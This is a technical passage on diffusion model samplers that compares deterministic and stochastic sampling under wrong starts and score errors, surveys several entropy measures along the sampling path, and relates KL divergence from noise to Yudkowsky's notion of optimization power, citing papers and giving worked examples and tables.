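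Using the typical set for single images also requires assuming that the average surprise within one image is predictable. This holds for Gaussian noise because its coordinates are independent, and *StressDream* uses this to define a typical set for single noise vectors. The assumption fails for photographs because legitimate photographs differ enormously in log-probability, as Guth and colleagues found.

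The definition also excludes outputs where the probability density is too high, but this makes little difference to the volume. *Intrinsic entropies of log-concave distributions* (2017) uses a one-sided version that keeps these outputs. For a Gaussian, the one-sided version is a solid ball instead of a thin shell. In high dimensions, nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface, so the two sets have almost the same log-volume.

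More seriously, the condition depends only on density, so, like log p as a utility, it can't detect a sampler that never visits the left hump.

Deterministic and stochastic samplers have different basins of attraction for the typical set. Suppose the target is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and a run starts from all zeros, a point that random noise practically never comes near. A perfect deterministic sampler returns the zeros unchanged, which is not a typical output. A perfect stochastic sampler replaces almost all of the start with fresh noise and returns an ordinary Gaussian draw. The stochastic sampler's basin therefore includes many atypical starts from which the deterministic sampler never reaches the typical set.

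### Starting from the wrong distribution

When the target is the distribution p, the corresponding perturbation is a change in the distribution of starting points. We can run the same perfect sampler on two large populations, one starting from the correct noise and the other from a different distribution. At noise level t, the first has distribution p_t and the second has distribution q_t.

For a target with a smooth density, the deterministic sampler is an invertible map. As with a change of coordinates, the stretching factor cancels from the ratio q_t/p_t at each moving point. Therefore

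KL(q_t‖p_t) is the same at every moment of the run

For the stochastic sampler, consider the states before and after one step as a pair. The divergence between the two populations' distributions of pairs splits up in two ways:

KL(pairs) = KL(before) + average KL(after, given before)

KL(pairs) = KL(after) + average KL(before, given after)

Both populations follow the same random rule, so the last term of the first line is zero. The last term of the second line is never negative. Together they give

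KL(after) ≤ KL(before)

This is the data-processing inequality. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Blessing of Randomness*, prove that for the standard stochastic sampler the decrease is strict whenever the two distributions differ. Schaeffer and colleagues extend the result to any amount of noise and to both directions of the divergence. In nats, KL(q_t‖p_t) falls at the rate

½ η g² E_q ‖∇ log(q_t/p_t)‖²

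which is zero when η is zero.

Suppose the two-humped sampler starts from a Gaussian centred at 1 instead of 0, which is 0.72 bits from the correct starting distribution. About 84% of the starts are positive, so the deterministic sampler puts 84% of its outputs on the right hump, and its output distribution is also 0.72 bits from p. If only 1% of the signal remains at the start of the run (α = 0.01), the stochastic sampler puts 51% of its outputs on the right hump, and its output distribution is about 0.0003 bits from p.

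Given the correct noise γ, both samplers produce exactly p, so no test on the resulting outputs can tell them apart. In Flint's terms, only the stochastic sampler has a basin of attraction in the space of distributions, because the deterministic sampler reaches p only from γ. The deterministic sampler can shrink errors measured in pixels, but the noisy distribution narrows as well, so an error of half a standard deviation remains half a standard deviation.

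A stochastic run is finite, so from a wrong start it gets close to p but doesn't reach it. The target therefore has to be a small neighbourhood of p.

### Experiments with wrong starts

Image editing provides a practical test. It often involves adding noise to an image, altering the noisy version by hand, and running the sampler from there, so the sampler starts from a distribution it was not built for. Nie and colleagues replaced the deterministic sampler with a stochastic one in several editing programs. When filling in missing parts of photographs, the stochastic version did better at 25, 50 and 100 steps, and its results at 25 steps beat the deterministic version's at 100. With large gaps and 50 steps, its perceptual distance from the original photographs was 0.345, compared with 0.361 for the deterministic version.

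In another task, a user drags part of a picture to a new position. Six participants compared pairs of edited images for 100 test cases and preferred the stochastic version. The theorems assume a perfect score and no step error, which Nie and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, but these experiments used trained networks and finite steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect more directly by changing the width of the starting noise. With networks trained on a one-dimensional mixture and on MNIST handwritten digits, the final quality stopped depending on the starting width once η was high enough. In a test with exact scores, they shifted the starting Gaussian by 50 and widened its standard deviation from 80 to 120, which put it about 0.6 bits from the correct one. The deterministic sampler kept that error, apart from small errors in the estimates, while the stochastic sampler removed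 much of it.

### When added noise hurts

Real scores contain errors, and fresh noise has a cost because a stochastic sampler relies on the score more heavily. If the learned score is off by ε, Schaeffer and colleagues show that KL(q_t‖p_t) changes during the run at the rate

½(1 + η) g² E_q[ε · ∇ log(q_t/p_t)] − ½ η g² E_q ‖∇ log(q_t/p_t)‖²

The first term multiplies the effect of the current score error by 1 + η, and the second removes old errors. Noise therefore helps when the accumulated errors are large compared with the current one, and hurts when the score error is largest near the end, when little time remains for correction.

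The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the data are Gaussian with variance 1, the starting noise has variance 37, and the learned score would be correct if every variance were 10% smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues' exact solution then gives the following output variances, where the correct value is 1.

| Variance of the starting noise | Deterministic (η = 0) | Standard stochastic (η = 1) | Limit of large η |
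|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1.49 times the correct value | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Noise improves the result from the correct start but worsens it from the wrong start, where the deterministic sampler happens to be perfect because its two errors cancel. The stochastic sampler's outputs barely depend on the start. So robustness to the start means the sampler settles near a distribution determined by its learned score, and that distribution may not be p.

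Trained models show the same variation. Schaeffer and colleagues compared three networks with the same architecture and nearly the same validation loss, and found that the effect of noise depended on when in the run each network's errors occurred. For one network, some values of η lowered KL(q‖p) but raised KL(p‖q), so whether noise improved the sampler depends on which divergence one measures. At those values, the stochastic sampler produced fewer outliers than the deterministic one but covered the target less completely.

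In *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) report that stochastic sampling did worse than deterministic sampling on CIFAR-10 with EDM, a strong network. The deterministic sampler had an FID of 1.97 (lower is better), while the best earlier stochastic sampler scored 2.27 with 63 network evaluations and 2.45 with 35. Part of the reason is that, with steps of size δ, the simplest stochastic method has an error of order δ^1.5 per step, compared with δ² for the simplest deterministic one.

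Their own method, Restart, runs the deterministic sampler most of the way, adds a large amount of noise to move the image back to an earlier stage, and runs the deterministic sampler again. This amounts to applying Flint's perturbation test several times during sampling. The added noise removes some of the accumulated error, and the deterministic runs keep the step errors small. With 43 evaluations, Restart reached an FID of 1.90 on the same network. Too many restarts made the FID worse again, and this happened after fewer restarts on the stronger network because it had less accumulated error to remove.

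An intermediate amount of noise is often best. Wu and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Kullback-Leibler Divergence Analysis of Generative Diffusion Models*, derive this trade-off from a single formula that covers both kinds of sampler. The best timing is less certain. In Schaeffer and colleagues' MNIST tests, adding noise only at the beginning was always harmful, because it amplified early score errors and no later noise corrected them. The models that benefited most did so when noise was added near the end of the run but not at the very end, although Schaeffer and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

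The trade-off also appears in discrete diffusion, which generates text or images by changing symbols instead of adding Gaussian noise. Some of these models corrupt data by masking symbols and others by replacing them at random. In *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion*, Yuan, Jeong and Aghazadeh (2026) calculate how much of a KL divergence can survive the corruption of a single symbol. If half the signal remains, masking can preserve up to 50% of the divergence, while random replacement can preserve at most 44% with 15 possible symbols and 25% with two.

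In the generating direction, their least random sampler for masked models has no guaranteed correction, while the one for random replacement always has some. In a test with 15 states and an exact score, the nearly deterministic sampler reached a low error faster, but with errors added to the score, the more random sampler ended closer to the target. A discrete version of Restart needed up to ten times fewer steps than standard samplers on images, but results on text were mixed.

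## Entropy changes along the sampling path

With a perfect score, deterministic and stochastic samplers pass through the same distributions p_t on the way from noise to p. Accounts of diffusion often call this a reduction in entropy, a phrase that covers at least five quantities, some of which rise while others fall during the same run. In the table, t = 0 is clean data and t = T is noise, so generation runs from T to 0.

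| Quantity | Definition | During generation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential entropy of the current state | h(p_t) | Can fall or rise | How spread out the states are, in the chosen units |
| KL divergence from noise | KL(p_t‖γ) | Rises from about 0 to KL(p‖γ) | How far the states depart from the starting noise |
| Conditional entropy | Entropy of the output x₀ given the state x_t | Falls | How much about the output is still open |
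| Thermodynamic entropy production | Average log-ratio of the probabilities of a noising path and its reversal | Noising produces it, and generation has to undo it | How irreversible the noising is |
| Neural entropy | ½∫ g² E‖e_θ‖² dt, where e_θ is the network's correction | Fixed once training ends | How much information the network holds for undoing the noise |

(The direction given for KL(p_t‖γ) assumes a noising process that leaves γ unchanged.)

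### Differential entropy and distance from noise

The change in differential entropy and the KL divergence from noise differ even for a one-dimensional Gaussian target N(0, s²). A deterministic sampler can reach this target by multiplying its starting noise by s, which changes the differential entropy by log₂ s bits. The KL divergence is (s² − 1 − ln s²) / (2 ln 2) bits.

| s | Change in differential entropy | KL(p‖γ) |
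|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −2 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +2 bits | 8.82 bits |

The sampler with s = 4 has the highest score in the table when optimization is measured relative to γ, because about 62% of its outputs lie beyond ±2, compared with only 4.6% of the noise. Its score would be negative if optimization were measured by the reduction in entropy.

An exact formula connects the two quantities. In one dimension,

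KL(p‖γ) = h(γ) − h(p) + ½ (E x² − 1) log₂ e

The last term depends only on the average squared output. For s = 4 it is 10.82 bits, which outweighs the 2 bits lost to higher entropy. The two-humped target has almost the same entropy as γ but an average square of 4.25, so nearly all of its 2.34 bits come from this term. Shrinking its outputs until their average square is 1 lowers the count to 1.04 bits, all from reduced entropy, so more than half of the original 2.34 bits came from the scale of the outputs.

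The two quantities can also move differently within one run. Stančević, Handke and Ambrogioni, in *Entropic Time Schedulers for Generative Diffusion Models*, give the rate at which noising changes the differential entropy, in nats:

dh(p_t)/dt = E(∇ · f) + ½ g² E‖∇ log p_t‖²

The first term is the effect of the drift f, which lowers entropy if it shrinks the signal. The second is the effect of the added noise, which always raises entropy. If the process adds noise without shrinking the signal, entropy rises throughout noising and so falls throughout generation. If it also shrinks the signal, entropy can switch between rising and falling partway. When generating the two humps, entropy starts at 2.05 bits, reaches about 2.54 bits when α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, and then returns to 2.05 bits. KL(p_t‖γ) only rises, from 0 at the start to 0.35 bits at the same intermediate point and 2.34 bits at the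 end.

### Conditional entropy

The conditional entropy of the output given the current state is

H(x₀ | x_t) = −E log₂ p(x₀ | x_t)

where p(x₀ | x_t) is the distribution of clean examples that could have produced the noisy state x_t. Suppose the target consists of two equally likely points, −1 and +1. At the start of generation the state contains practically no information about which point will come out, so the conditional entropy is 1 bit. At the end it is 0. The table follows this target as the noise level σ falls, in units where noising doesn't shrink the signal. The KL column applies after rescaling the states to variance 1, so that γ is the right comparison.

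| σ | Differential entropy | KL from noise | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.38 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | −0.27 | 2.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | −3.60 | 5.64 | 0.00 |

At σ = 1, about half of the uncertainty about the output is gone, but the distribution of states is still within 0.01 bits of a Gaussian. By σ = 0.1, almost no uncertainty about the output remains. Each further halving of the noise lowers the differential entropy by one bit and raises the KL divergence by one bit, without limit, because the states concentrate ever more tightly around two points, which have zero volume.

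The last two columns are linked. If the outputs have an average square of 1, then at every noise level

information about x₀ in x_t + KL from noise = ½ log₂ (1 + 1/σ²)

per dimension. At σ = 1, for example, 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. The total depends only on the noise level, so the closer the states are to Gaussian, the more information they contain about the output. If the target is γ itself, the KL divergence stays at zero and the state gains information about the output as fast as possible. A stochastic sampler for that target settles a great deal about its output while doing no optimization relative to γ.

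For a deterministic sampler, the current state determines the output. The conditional entropy therefore describes the noising process, where many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, rather than any remaining randomness in the sampler.

### Twenty Questions with a forgetful oracle

Stančević and Ambrogioni also use Twenty Questions to explain how noise can supply information. Suppose the oracle, the player who answers, forgot to pick an item and answers at random. If a question would leave 7 of 8 items on a "yes" and 1 on a "no", the oracle answers yes with probability 7/8. The questioner can't distinguish this from the ordinary game, and each answer removes just as much uncertainty. After enough questions exactly one item is left, so the game generates a random item.

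In the analogy, the score corresponds to the questioner and the fresh noise to the oracle. The 7-to-1 split yields only 0.54 bits because the answer is mostly predictable. Similarly, the score can tilt the odds of each random step so that less of the outcome depends on the noise.

Stančević and Ambrogioni measure this with the rate at which noising raises the conditional entropy, which is also the rate at which generation lowers it:

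(ν²/2) (D/σ² − E‖∇ log p_t(x_t)‖²)

The formula is for noising that doesn't shrink the signal, and gives nats per unit of time.

- ν is the strength of the noise at time t, written g in the earlier equations, so ν² is the variance added per unit of time.
- D is the number of coordinates, such as 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.
- σ² is the total noise variance added so far.
- E‖∇ log p_t(x_t)‖² is the average squared length of the score over noisy states.

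The term D/σ² is the average squared length the score would have if the clean image were known. The score would then be −z/σ, and each of the D coordinates of the noise z has an average square of 1. The actual score averages the vectors given by all the clean images that could have produced the state. When these vectors point in different directions, they partly cancel, which makes the score shorter. The difference between the two terms therefore grows as the possible clean images differ more.

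It is also a prediction error. Since the score equals −E(z | x_t)/σ, the bracket is

E‖z − E(z | x_t)‖² / σ²

The numerator is the smallest squared error a network can achieve when predicting the noise. The formula is a form of the I-MMSE relation, a standard identity linking information to this minimum error. The conditional entropy rate can therefore be measured from the prediction error that training already records at each noise level.

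The rate depends on how the data are distributed. If the data consist of a single point, the two terms are equal and the rate is zero, because only one outcome is possible. If the data are an extremely wide Gaussian, the score almost vanishes and the rate approaches its maximum of Dν²/(2σ²). If the Gaussian lies on a flat surface with fewer than D dimensions, the dimension of the surface replaces D in this formula. For the grey pictures considered earlier, which use a third of the dimensions, the maximum would be a third as high.

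Conditional entropy falls fastest where the score has the least effect. In a stochastic sampler, the rate of this fall measures how much the noise determines the output, while the score suppresses changes that would move the output away from the data. Conditional entropy is therefore a poor measure of optimization power, even though it always falls during generation.

The entropy also falls only on average. In an example with four data points at ±1.7 and ±2.3, Stančević and Ambrogioni show individual runs whose outcome becomes less certain for a while. A state that was close to settling on one point can drift back to where several are plausible.

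### The effort of the learned correction

KL divergence from noise does correspond to something the network adds. Take the variance-preserving process, in which the drift shrinks the signal just enough to keep γ unchanged:

dx = −½ β x dt + √β dw

Here β sets the speed of noising. Since ∇ log γ(x) = −x, the probability in this process moves with velocity

v = −½ β x − ½ β ∇ log p_t = −½ β ∇ log (p_t/γ)

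The divergence KL(p_t‖γ) changes at the rate E[v · ∇ log (p_t/γ)], which equals −½ β E‖∇ log (p_t/γ)‖². Adding up these changes from t = 0 to t = T gives

KL(p₀‖γ) = KL(p_T‖γ) + ½ E ∫ β ‖∇ log (p_t/γ)‖² dt

in nats. After a long noising process KL(p_T‖γ) is close to zero, so nearly all of the divergence is in the integral.

To see what the integral measures, write the stochastic sampler's equation with time s running in the direction of generation:

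dx = −½ β x ds + β ∇ log (p_t/γ) ds + √β dw

Without the middle term, this is the noising process again. It starts from the Gaussian γ and its distribution remains γ, so the sampler produces Gaussian noise. The middle term is therefore the whole learned correction.

Switching the correction on changes how probable each path is. By Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on random paths, two processes with the same start and the same noise but different drifts have a KL divergence between their paths equal to

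½ E ∫ ‖difference in drift‖² / β ds

When the difference is the correction, this expression is the integral above. It can be read as effort, because it grows with the square of the correction and because the same correction adds more to the integral when there is little noise. The identity then equates the KL divergence from noise with the effort of the correction plus a small term for the mismatch at the start.

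The deterministic sampler passes through the same p_t, so its KL divergence from noise rises at the same rate. But this rate can't be interpreted as a comparison of paths with and without the correction. When there is no noise, switching the correction off leaves every point where it started, so the two sets of paths have almost nothing in common.

### The Föllmer process and optimization power per unit time

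No correction can produce p with less effort, because the data-processing inequality implies that the divergence between the two path distributions is at least the divergence between their endpoint distributions, KL(p‖γ). *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* treats control problems of this kind in general as minimizing entropy over paths.

The classic solution is the Föllmer process, named after the mathematician Hans Föllmer. A particle starts at zero and undergoes standard Brownian motion for one unit of time, which would leave it distributed as γ. Someone wants to add a drift u so that it ends up distributed as p instead. The least possible effort is

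min ½ E ∫ ‖u‖² dt = KL(p‖γ)

in nats, and the Föllmer process achieves it. Its position at time t, divided by t, is distributed as the final output plus Gaussian noise of variance (1 − t)/t. Apart from this rescaling and a different clock, it is the perfect stochastic sampler run from infinitely high noise.

For example, suppose the target is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. A steady push of 1 takes half a nat, or 0.72 bits, which equals the KL divergence. A push of 2 during the first half of the time and none afterwards gives the same outputs but takes twice as much.

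The integral also suggests a definition of optimization power per unit time, relative to γ:

½ β E‖∇ log (p_t/γ)‖²

For the two-humped sampler with β = 1 and a run of 10 time units, the first 9 units add about 0.35 bits and the last adds about 2.0. The rate per unit time depends on how time is scaled. Doubling β doubles the rate at each noise level and halves the time spent there, so the total remains 2.34 bits. Comparing the rates of two samplers therefore requires a common unit, such as bits per halving of the noise level or bits per network evaluation.

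### Thermodynamic entropy production

In physics, entropy production measures how easily one could tell a film of a process from the same film played backward. Yu and Huang (2024), in *Nonequilbrium physics of generative diffusion models*, apply this idea to noising. They divide the probability of each noising path by the probability of the reversed path under the same noising dynamics, then take the logarithm of the ratio. The result is the sum of the change in the state's entropy and a change in the environment, which corresponds to heat.

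In a simulation of 10,000 paths with data from two Gaussian clusters, some paths had a negative total entropy change. The average over paths can't be negative, which is the second law of thermodynamics in this setting.

For the variance-preserving process, the average heat term is ½(E‖x₀‖² − E‖x_T‖²) nats. The Gaussian targets show that this same term separates KL divergence from differential entropy.

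| s | Change in the state's entropy during noising | Change in the environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +2 bits | −0.68 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 4 | −2 bits | +10.82 bits | 8.82 bits |

Noising produces a total thermodynamic entropy of KL(p₀‖γ) − KL(p_T‖γ), which is also the effort of the correction. So for this noising process, the entropy produced equals the optimization relative to γ that generation requires.

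Stančević and Ambrogioni consider thermodynamic entropy the wrong quantity for understanding generation, because it measures the irreversibility of noising and not the uncertainty about a particular output. That is a good reason to use conditional entropy for studying what remains undecided, but it is also a reason to prefer thermodynamic entropy for measuring how far a sampler departs from noise.

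Entropy production may also affect accuracy. In *Speed-accuracy trade-off for the diffusion models*, Ikeda, Uda and colleagues (2024) use the rate of entropy production during noising to bound the errors in generated data. Of the three noising schedules they compared on one-dimensional examples, the most accurate was based on optimal transport, which moves the distribution from data to noise along the shortest route.

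### Neural entropy

*Neural Entropy* (Premkumar, 2024) examines how much information a network must store to turn noise back into data. It starts from a question Schrödinger raised in 1931 about how likely the particles in a drop of ink are to drift back to their original arrangement by chance after spreading through water. For M independent particles and a long enough wait, the probability falls off roughly as 2^(−M KL(p‖γ)), where γ is the fully mixed state and p is the original arrangement. This is the same calculation as the earlier one for batches, with particles in place of outputs. Schrödinger's question is therefore a version of Yudkowsky's question about how probable a result would be without optimization, applied to diffusion.

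A network makes this improbable event routine by adding its correction. Premkumar writes the learned score as

learned score = ∇ log p_eq + e_θ

where p_eq is the distribution that the noising process would settle into and e_θ is what the network has to learn. The neural entropy is the total squared size of e_θ:

S_NN = ½ ∫ g² E‖e_θ‖² dt

Neural entropy is averaged over noisy versions of the data. In the variance-preserving process, p_eq is γ, so for a perfect network the neural entropy equals both the effort of the correction and the thermodynamic entropy production. Neural entropy doesn't change during sampling because it is a property of the trained network and its noising process as a whole.

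If the data are already distributed as p_eq, no correction is needed and a perfect network has a neural entropy of zero. Using the whole score in the formula, without separating out p_eq, would give a positive number even though the network needs no stored information to turn noise into noise.

Neural entropy depends on how the noise is added as well as on the data, so, like optimization power, it has no single value for a given dataset. One design that Premkumar discusses makes the paths nearly straight by ending at a very narrow Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀. If the data follow a standard Gaussian, the correction takes 0 bits per dimension with σ₀ = 1 but about 68 bits per dimension with σ₀ = 0.1. Straighter paths can need fewer steps while requiring the network to store much more information.

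Premkumar measured neural entropy for image models trained on different numbers of images. Neural entropy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling of the training set added about the same amount, whereas the space needed to store the images individually would double. The quality of the generated images improved in a pattern similar to the growth in neural entropy.

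A real network can hold less than the full amount. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this can happen if training ends before the network has absorbed everything. Premkumar points out that a shortfall isn't always bad, because a network that stored everything about a finite training set would memorize it.

### Entropic time schedulers

Conditional entropy can help decide where to place a sampler's steps. Each step requires running the network, so a sampler might have only 16 or 32 steps to cover the whole range of noise levels. Stančević and colleagues proposed spacing the steps so that each one removes the same amount of conditional entropy. They estimated the entropy from the prediction errors of already trained models, and the resulting schedule does not depend on the time parameterization of the original noising process.

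The first test of the entropic schedule used exact scores in one dimension. When the target was a set of 15 points, the schedule came much closer to the target in KL divergence than the alternatives did. It also did better for 15 narrow, well-separated Gaussians, but not when the Gaussians overlapped.

A schedule whose steps each remove equal entropy failed on photographs, producing unrecognizable images. Conditional entropy has no lower limit for continuous data. Once the noise is small, each halving of the noise removes about another bit for every dimension in which the data vary, even if the change is invisible. The schedule therefore spends many of its steps on noise that hardly matters.

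Stančević and colleagues multiplied the entropy rate by the noise level σ before adding it up, so that entropy reductions late in sampling count for less. They took this weighting from a case where the best schedule is known. For Gaussian data with standard deviation c, the best schedule for a simple deterministic sampler has equal steps in arctan(σ/c), and the rescaled entropy gives exactly this schedule. If the noise runs from very high to very low, about half of the steps fall above σ = c and half below.

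The table gives results for a large model that generates 512 × 512 images from ImageNet categories. The standard schedule is from EDM, and lower FID is better.

| Sampler | Network evaluations | FID, standard schedule | FID, rescaled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 16 | 30.39 | 13.38 |
| Stochastic | 32 | 8.80 | 3.83 |
| Stochastic | 64 | 3.81 | 2.60 |
| Deterministic | 16 | 9.68 | 5.91 |
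| Deterministic | 32 | 3.47 | 2.78 |
| Deterministic | 64 | 2.41 | 2.14 |

The new schedule helps most when there are few steps, because their placement matters most then. On 64 × 64 photographs of faces, it lowered the deterministic sampler's FID from 11.13 to 8.10 at 16 evaluations.

The new schedule did not improve every result. For a smaller ImageNet model with the deterministic sampler at 16 evaluations, a second quality measure, FD-DINOv2, barely changed (156.46 with the standard schedule and 157.32 with the new one, where lower is better). The new schedule also made images somewhat darker. It did worse than the standard schedule with second-order solvers, which look ahead to the next noise level before each step. Stančević and colleagues suspect that such solvers need a different definition of information transfer.

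These experiments are good evidence that the conditional entropy rate helps locate the important part of a run. They don't support treating each bit as equally valuable, because the schedule that did so was the one that failed on images.

### Errors in the learned score

All of these identities assume the exact score. For conditional entropy the effect of an error is simple, because the estimate comes from the training loss, and that includes the network's own mistakes:

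estimated rate = true rate + ½ g² × (average squared error of the score)

The estimate is therefore never too low if there is enough data to measure the loss accurately. A high value could mean that the output is not yet determined at that noise level, or only that the network performs poorly there.

For the sampler's output, Wu and Zhang start from an exact account of the error. If q_t is the sampler's distribution at noise level t and its starting noise is γ, then

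KL(p₀‖q₀) = KL(p_T‖γ) + ∫ e_p(t) dt

where e_p is the rate at which KL(p_t‖q_t) grows during generation. From this they derive an upper bound for a continuous process that closely tracks the simplest stochastic sampler:

KL(p₀‖q₀) ≤ C₁ h² + C₂ ε² + starting error

Here h is the step size, ε² is the squared score error added up over the run, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on h or ε. The starting error shrinks exponentially with the length of the noising process. Halving the step size divides the first term by four, whereas older arguments that compared whole paths guaranteed only a halving.

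The bound requires a smooth target, which excludes stored photographs because they have no density. Wu and Zhang handle such targets by stopping the sampler at a small noise level δ and comparing its output with slightly noisy data. The constants are finite for every positive δ but can grow without limit as δ goes to zero.

Even a small KL(p₀‖q₀) is weak evidence of a sampler's optimization power. If the model from the earlier example draws from p 1% of the time and from the noise distribution γ the other 99%, KL(p‖q) is at most 6.6 bits, but KL(q‖γ) is at most 1% of KL(p‖γ). For photographs with the small amount of added noise used earlier, this model would lack nearly all of the 18,357 or more bits of optimization power.

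The effort of the correction gives a direct check on the sampler that was actually built. Suppose it starts from γ, takes very small steps and uses an imperfect correction e_θ. The argument about paths and endpoints still holds, with the average now taken over the sampler's own runs:

KL(q‖γ) ≤ ½ E_q ∫ β ‖e_θ‖² dt

Equality holds only if none of the correction is wasted. A network that pushes too hard early and then pushes back uses more effort than its outputs require, like the push of 2 in the earlier example. Neural entropy doesn't provide this guarantee, because it averages over noisy versions of the data, and an imperfect sampler may visit states quite different from those.

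## Which features of the output the bits determine

A bit counts the same whether it concerns the subject of a picture or the exact shade of one pixel. For CIFAR-10, at least 17,357 bits separate a perfect sampler from random pixels, and choosing one of the ten classes takes at most 3.3 of them. For 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures, the total is at least 62,546 bits, and choosing one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10. In both cases the class makes up at most about 0.02% of the total.

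Any count splits exactly into a part for the label and a part for everything else. If Z is a label that depends only on the output x, then

KL(p‖μ) = KL for Z + average KL for x given Z

If the baseline produces ten classes equally often, the first term is at most 3.3 bits, which a sampler reaches by always producing the same class. The term is zero for a sampler that also produces the classes equally often. For the two-humped target, if the label is the side of zero on which the output falls, it contributes nothing to the 2.34 bits, because the target and the Gaussian noise both fall on each side half the time.

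These figures assume that every output belongs to one of the ten classes. If the baseline is random pixels, we need an eleventh label, "nothing recognizable", because almost no such picture shows anything recognizable. The first term could then be thousands of bits. The share of the bits that goes to features people care about therefore depends on whether they care which class they get or whether they get a recognizable picture at all.

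In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes optimization as moving entropy between variables. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit must go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so entropy has fallen relative to people's preferences. Yudkowsky argues that the second law would make optimization impossible if preferences didn't separate the variables that matter from the rest.

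A sampler that produces only cats reduces the entropy of the output's class to zero. If a sampler instead follows the CIFAR-10 distribution, each run still produces an image of one definite class, but the ten classes are equally likely across runs, so the class keeps its full 3.3 bits of entropy.

### Imperceptible detail

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) gives an early measurement of how much of an image's information is fine detail. It treats a diffusion model as a code that first transmits a very slightly noisy version of the image and then the corrections that make it exact. On CIFAR-10, the model with the best-looking samples needed 1.78 bits per colour value for the noisy version and 1.97 for the corrections. Without the corrections, the typical error was only 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 255, so more than half of the bits per image (6,052 of 11,520)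 described imperceptible detail.

However, those bits measure code length, which is what remains of the raw size after the optimization power is subtracted. A raw colour value takes 8 bits and this model's code takes 3.75, so the model puts the photographs at least 4.25 bits per value from random pixels. Those 4.25 bits also divide into a visible part and an imperceptible part. The noise in the slightly noisy version has a standard deviation of about 1.3 levels. Recovering an exact value from that version takes about 2.40 bits if the pixels are random, and at most 1.97 if they come from photographs. The imperceptible part is the difference, 0.43 bits, or about a tenth of the 4.25.

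| | Code length per image | Count from random pixels, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Visible content | 5,468 bits | about 11,700 bits |
| Imperceptible detail | 6,052 bits | about 1,300 bits |

This fits Yudkowsky's description fairly well. The fine detail of photographs is nearly as random as noise, so a sampler that reproduces this detail leaves most of the detail's entropy in place. Most of the bits come from structure that people can see, though the class label accounts for almost none of them.

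The 2020 split describes an early model. Later models code the same photographs in as little as 2.35 bits per value. If the corrections still took 1.97 of those bits, only 0.38 would remain for everything visible, so at least some of the 1.97 was probably inefficiency in the code. However, the 2.35 figure is a total and doesn't show how the bits are split in the later models.

Later work has mostly used the idea for compression. In *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (2022), Theis, Hoffman and colleagues transmit a noisy version of an image and let the receiver's diffusion model fill in the rest. The sender can stop at any noise level, so one model works for every file size. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, their method beat HiFiC, the leading generative compression method at the time. They also proved that at high bit rates a deterministic reconstruction has half the squared error of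 a stochastic one, a gain of 3 decibels. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) puts the number of bits needed to send a noisy state at roughly the information it contains about the image. According to *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (2026), Vonderfecht and Liu applied the method in 2025 to large image generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

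### Label entropy

To find out when a run settles a particular feature, we can replace the whole output in the conditional entropy with a label:

H(Z | x_t) = −E Σ_k P(k | x_t) log₂ P(k | x_t)

Here P(k | x_t) is the probability that the clean image behind the noisy state x_t has label k. For ten equally common classes, label entropy starts near 3.3 bits and falls to zero by the end if the class of the finished image is unambiguous. Label entropy can't fall below zero, whereas the entropy of the whole output can keep falling as the noise shrinks.

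When α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, the uncertainty about which of the two humps the output will land on has already fallen from 1 bit to 0.28 bits, although the KL divergence from noise is only 0.35 bits.

For a trained image model nobody knows P(k | x_t), but Handke, Koulischer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, estimated it during sampling. Before each step, a network trained on one class predicts the average next state, m_c, and a reference network predicts its own, m. After the random step, the probability of the class rises if m_c was closer to the actual state:

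ln P(c | x_t) = ln P(c | x_{t+1}) − (‖x_t − m_c‖² − ‖x_t − m‖²) / 2s²

where s² is the variance of the noise in that step, and steps count down from noise to image. This is Bayes' rule, applied once per step. Averaging the resulting entropies over many runs gives the label entropy. The update relies on the randomness of each step, so it needs a stochastic sampler.

Handke and colleagues trained one model on all of CIFAR-10 and separate models on airplanes, birds, cars, cats and deer. They compared classes in pairs and also compared each class with everything else, which they represented with the general model. Each estimate used 1,000 runs for each side of the comparison and 1,000 steps per run. Label entropy fell fastest in the middle of sampling and hardly changed at the end. The fastest fall came earlier for pairs of very different classes, such as deer and cars. They didn't test any intervention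 in this first study.

### Why labels settle in the middle of a run

A follow-up, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, explains the timing with an exact formula. Noising raises the label entropy, and generation lowers it, at the rate

(g²/4) Σ_r Σ_s P(r) E[ P(s | x_t) ‖score_r − score_s‖² | class r ]

in nats, where score_r is the score of the noisy data from class r alone. A pair of classes contributes only if the state leaves real doubt between them and their scores point in different directions. At high noise there is plenty of doubt, but the scores nearly coincide. At low noise the scores differ a lot, but the state has already ruled out one of the classes.

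For two Gaussian classes with the same variance, a single number controls both conditions. In units where noising doesn't shrink the signal, it is

λ = (distance between the class means)² / (variance within a class + σ²)

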